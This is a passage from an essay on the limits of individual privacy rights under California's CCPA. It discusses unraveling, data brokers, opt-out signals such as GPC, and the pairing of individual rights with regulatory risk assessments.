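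Refusing to share data can even count against a person, a problem Scott Peppet described in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Suppose an insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it track them. Of 1,000 drivers, 800 are careful and 200 are risky. If 600 of the careful drivers accept but only 20 of the risky ones do, then 180 of the 380 who decline are risky. The insurer can now treat anyone who declines as having a 47% chance of being a risky driver, compared with 20% for the whole group. The CCPA forbids retaliation against people who use their rights under the law, but those rights probably don't include turning down a voluntary tracker.

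### Where a refusal still works

These arguments are strongest for the data a company uses to find a pattern. The company still needs some information about a person to apply the pattern to them. The shop cannot guess that a customer is pregnant unless it sees what she buys. The language model in Zaman and Garimella's study learned its associations from other people's writing, but it needed some of each user's own messages to guess their gender or country.

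A refusal can therefore work when a company has to get that information from someone else. General Motors sold driving data to two data brokers, which used it to build risk scores for car insurers. Gueorguieva and her colleagues report that some drivers paid more or could not get insurance. If a driver had known about the sales and stopped the sale of their own data, the brokers would have had no record of that driver's braking to score, however many other drivers they had studied.

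But the CCPA gives people much less control over information that a company already has, unless it is sensitive.

Predicting something about a person from other people's data can be harmless, as when a doctor warns a smoker about cancer. The harm usually comes from what someone does with the prediction, such as charging the person more or refusing them a job. That is a reason to regulate those uses directly rather than rely on individuals to opt out.

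One person's refusal prevents the harm only when the prediction depends on data about her that the company cannot get or use without her cooperation.

### What requests can reveal

Defenders of individual rights can reply that requests are useful even when they do not protect the person who makes them, because they produce evidence. The agency's investigation of Tractor Supply began with a complaint from one consumer in Placerville, California, and led to changes that apply to all the company's Californian customers and job applicants.

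Workers can also pool what they learn. Suppose 40 of the parcel company's drivers ask to see their files, and 12 of the 20 drivers over 50 have the label "likely to leave", compared with 4 of the 20 younger drivers. No driver could have seen this pattern from her own file. It would not prove discrimination, since older drivers might be closer to retirement, but it would give the drivers something specific to take to the agency or a lawyer. Uber drivers in Europe have used access requests in a similar way.

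Researchers have relied on such rights too. The Irvine access study consisted entirely of requests that any Californian could make, and it was possible only because the law requires brokers to register. The Attorney General's office cited research by academics and consumer groups as one reason for its rule requiring large businesses to publish figures on the requests they receive.

This reply is partly convincing, but it depends on the same companies answering access requests honestly. A broker that ignores a request also keeps its inferences out of the evidence. Only 9% of brokers publish all the required figures, so regulators and researchers have a very incomplete record.

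### Refusing once instead of hundreds of times

Solove's objection about time is easier to answer. Turning on a browser signal takes seconds, while sending opt-outs to 358 brokers one by one takes 20 hours.

Earlier signals of this kind failed because companies could ignore them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, explains that Do Not Track, a browser setting proposed in 2009, eventually reached every major browser but never had legal force. An older system that let websites describe their practices in a form browsers could read also lacked enforcement. GPC is different because regulators can fine a company that ignores it, and attorneys general in California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought cases over it.

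Browsers must offer such a signal from January 2027, and many more people may then use it. If they do, the low number of opt-outs could rise quickly, and a company would find it harder to claim that it had overlooked a few requests. The signal would still not stop the shop from making its own predictions about its customers.

### Rules that protect people who never ask

Some of California's rules apply even if no one makes a request. In *Binary Governance* (2019), Margot Kaminski described European law as having two tracks. Individuals use their rights to see, correct and contest what a company does with their data, while companies and regulators manage the risks of whole systems through tools such as impact assessments and audits. Kaminski argued that each track makes up for weaknesses in the other. Regulators may see patterns across thousands of decisions that an individual cannot, but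 they may miss the harm to a particular person, who can explain why the decision about her was wrong.

California now has both tracks, because it also requires risk assessments and limits the purposes for which businesses may use data. If the agency decided that predicting pregnancies from purchases was disproportionate, the shop would have to stop doing it to all its Californian customers, including those who had never read a privacy notice. Such a rule answers Viljoen's objection better than any individual right could, because it applies to the practice regardless of who took part in it.

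The second track also has problems, because businesses assess themselves, mostly out of public view. Kaminski similarly argued that European law gave the public too little insight into how companies and regulators manage risks. Most people will not know that an assessment exists, let alone whether it is wrong. California's regulators can demand to see one, but they have to choose which of thousands of businesses to ask. They may learn where to look from the complaint of a customer who has seen her own file.
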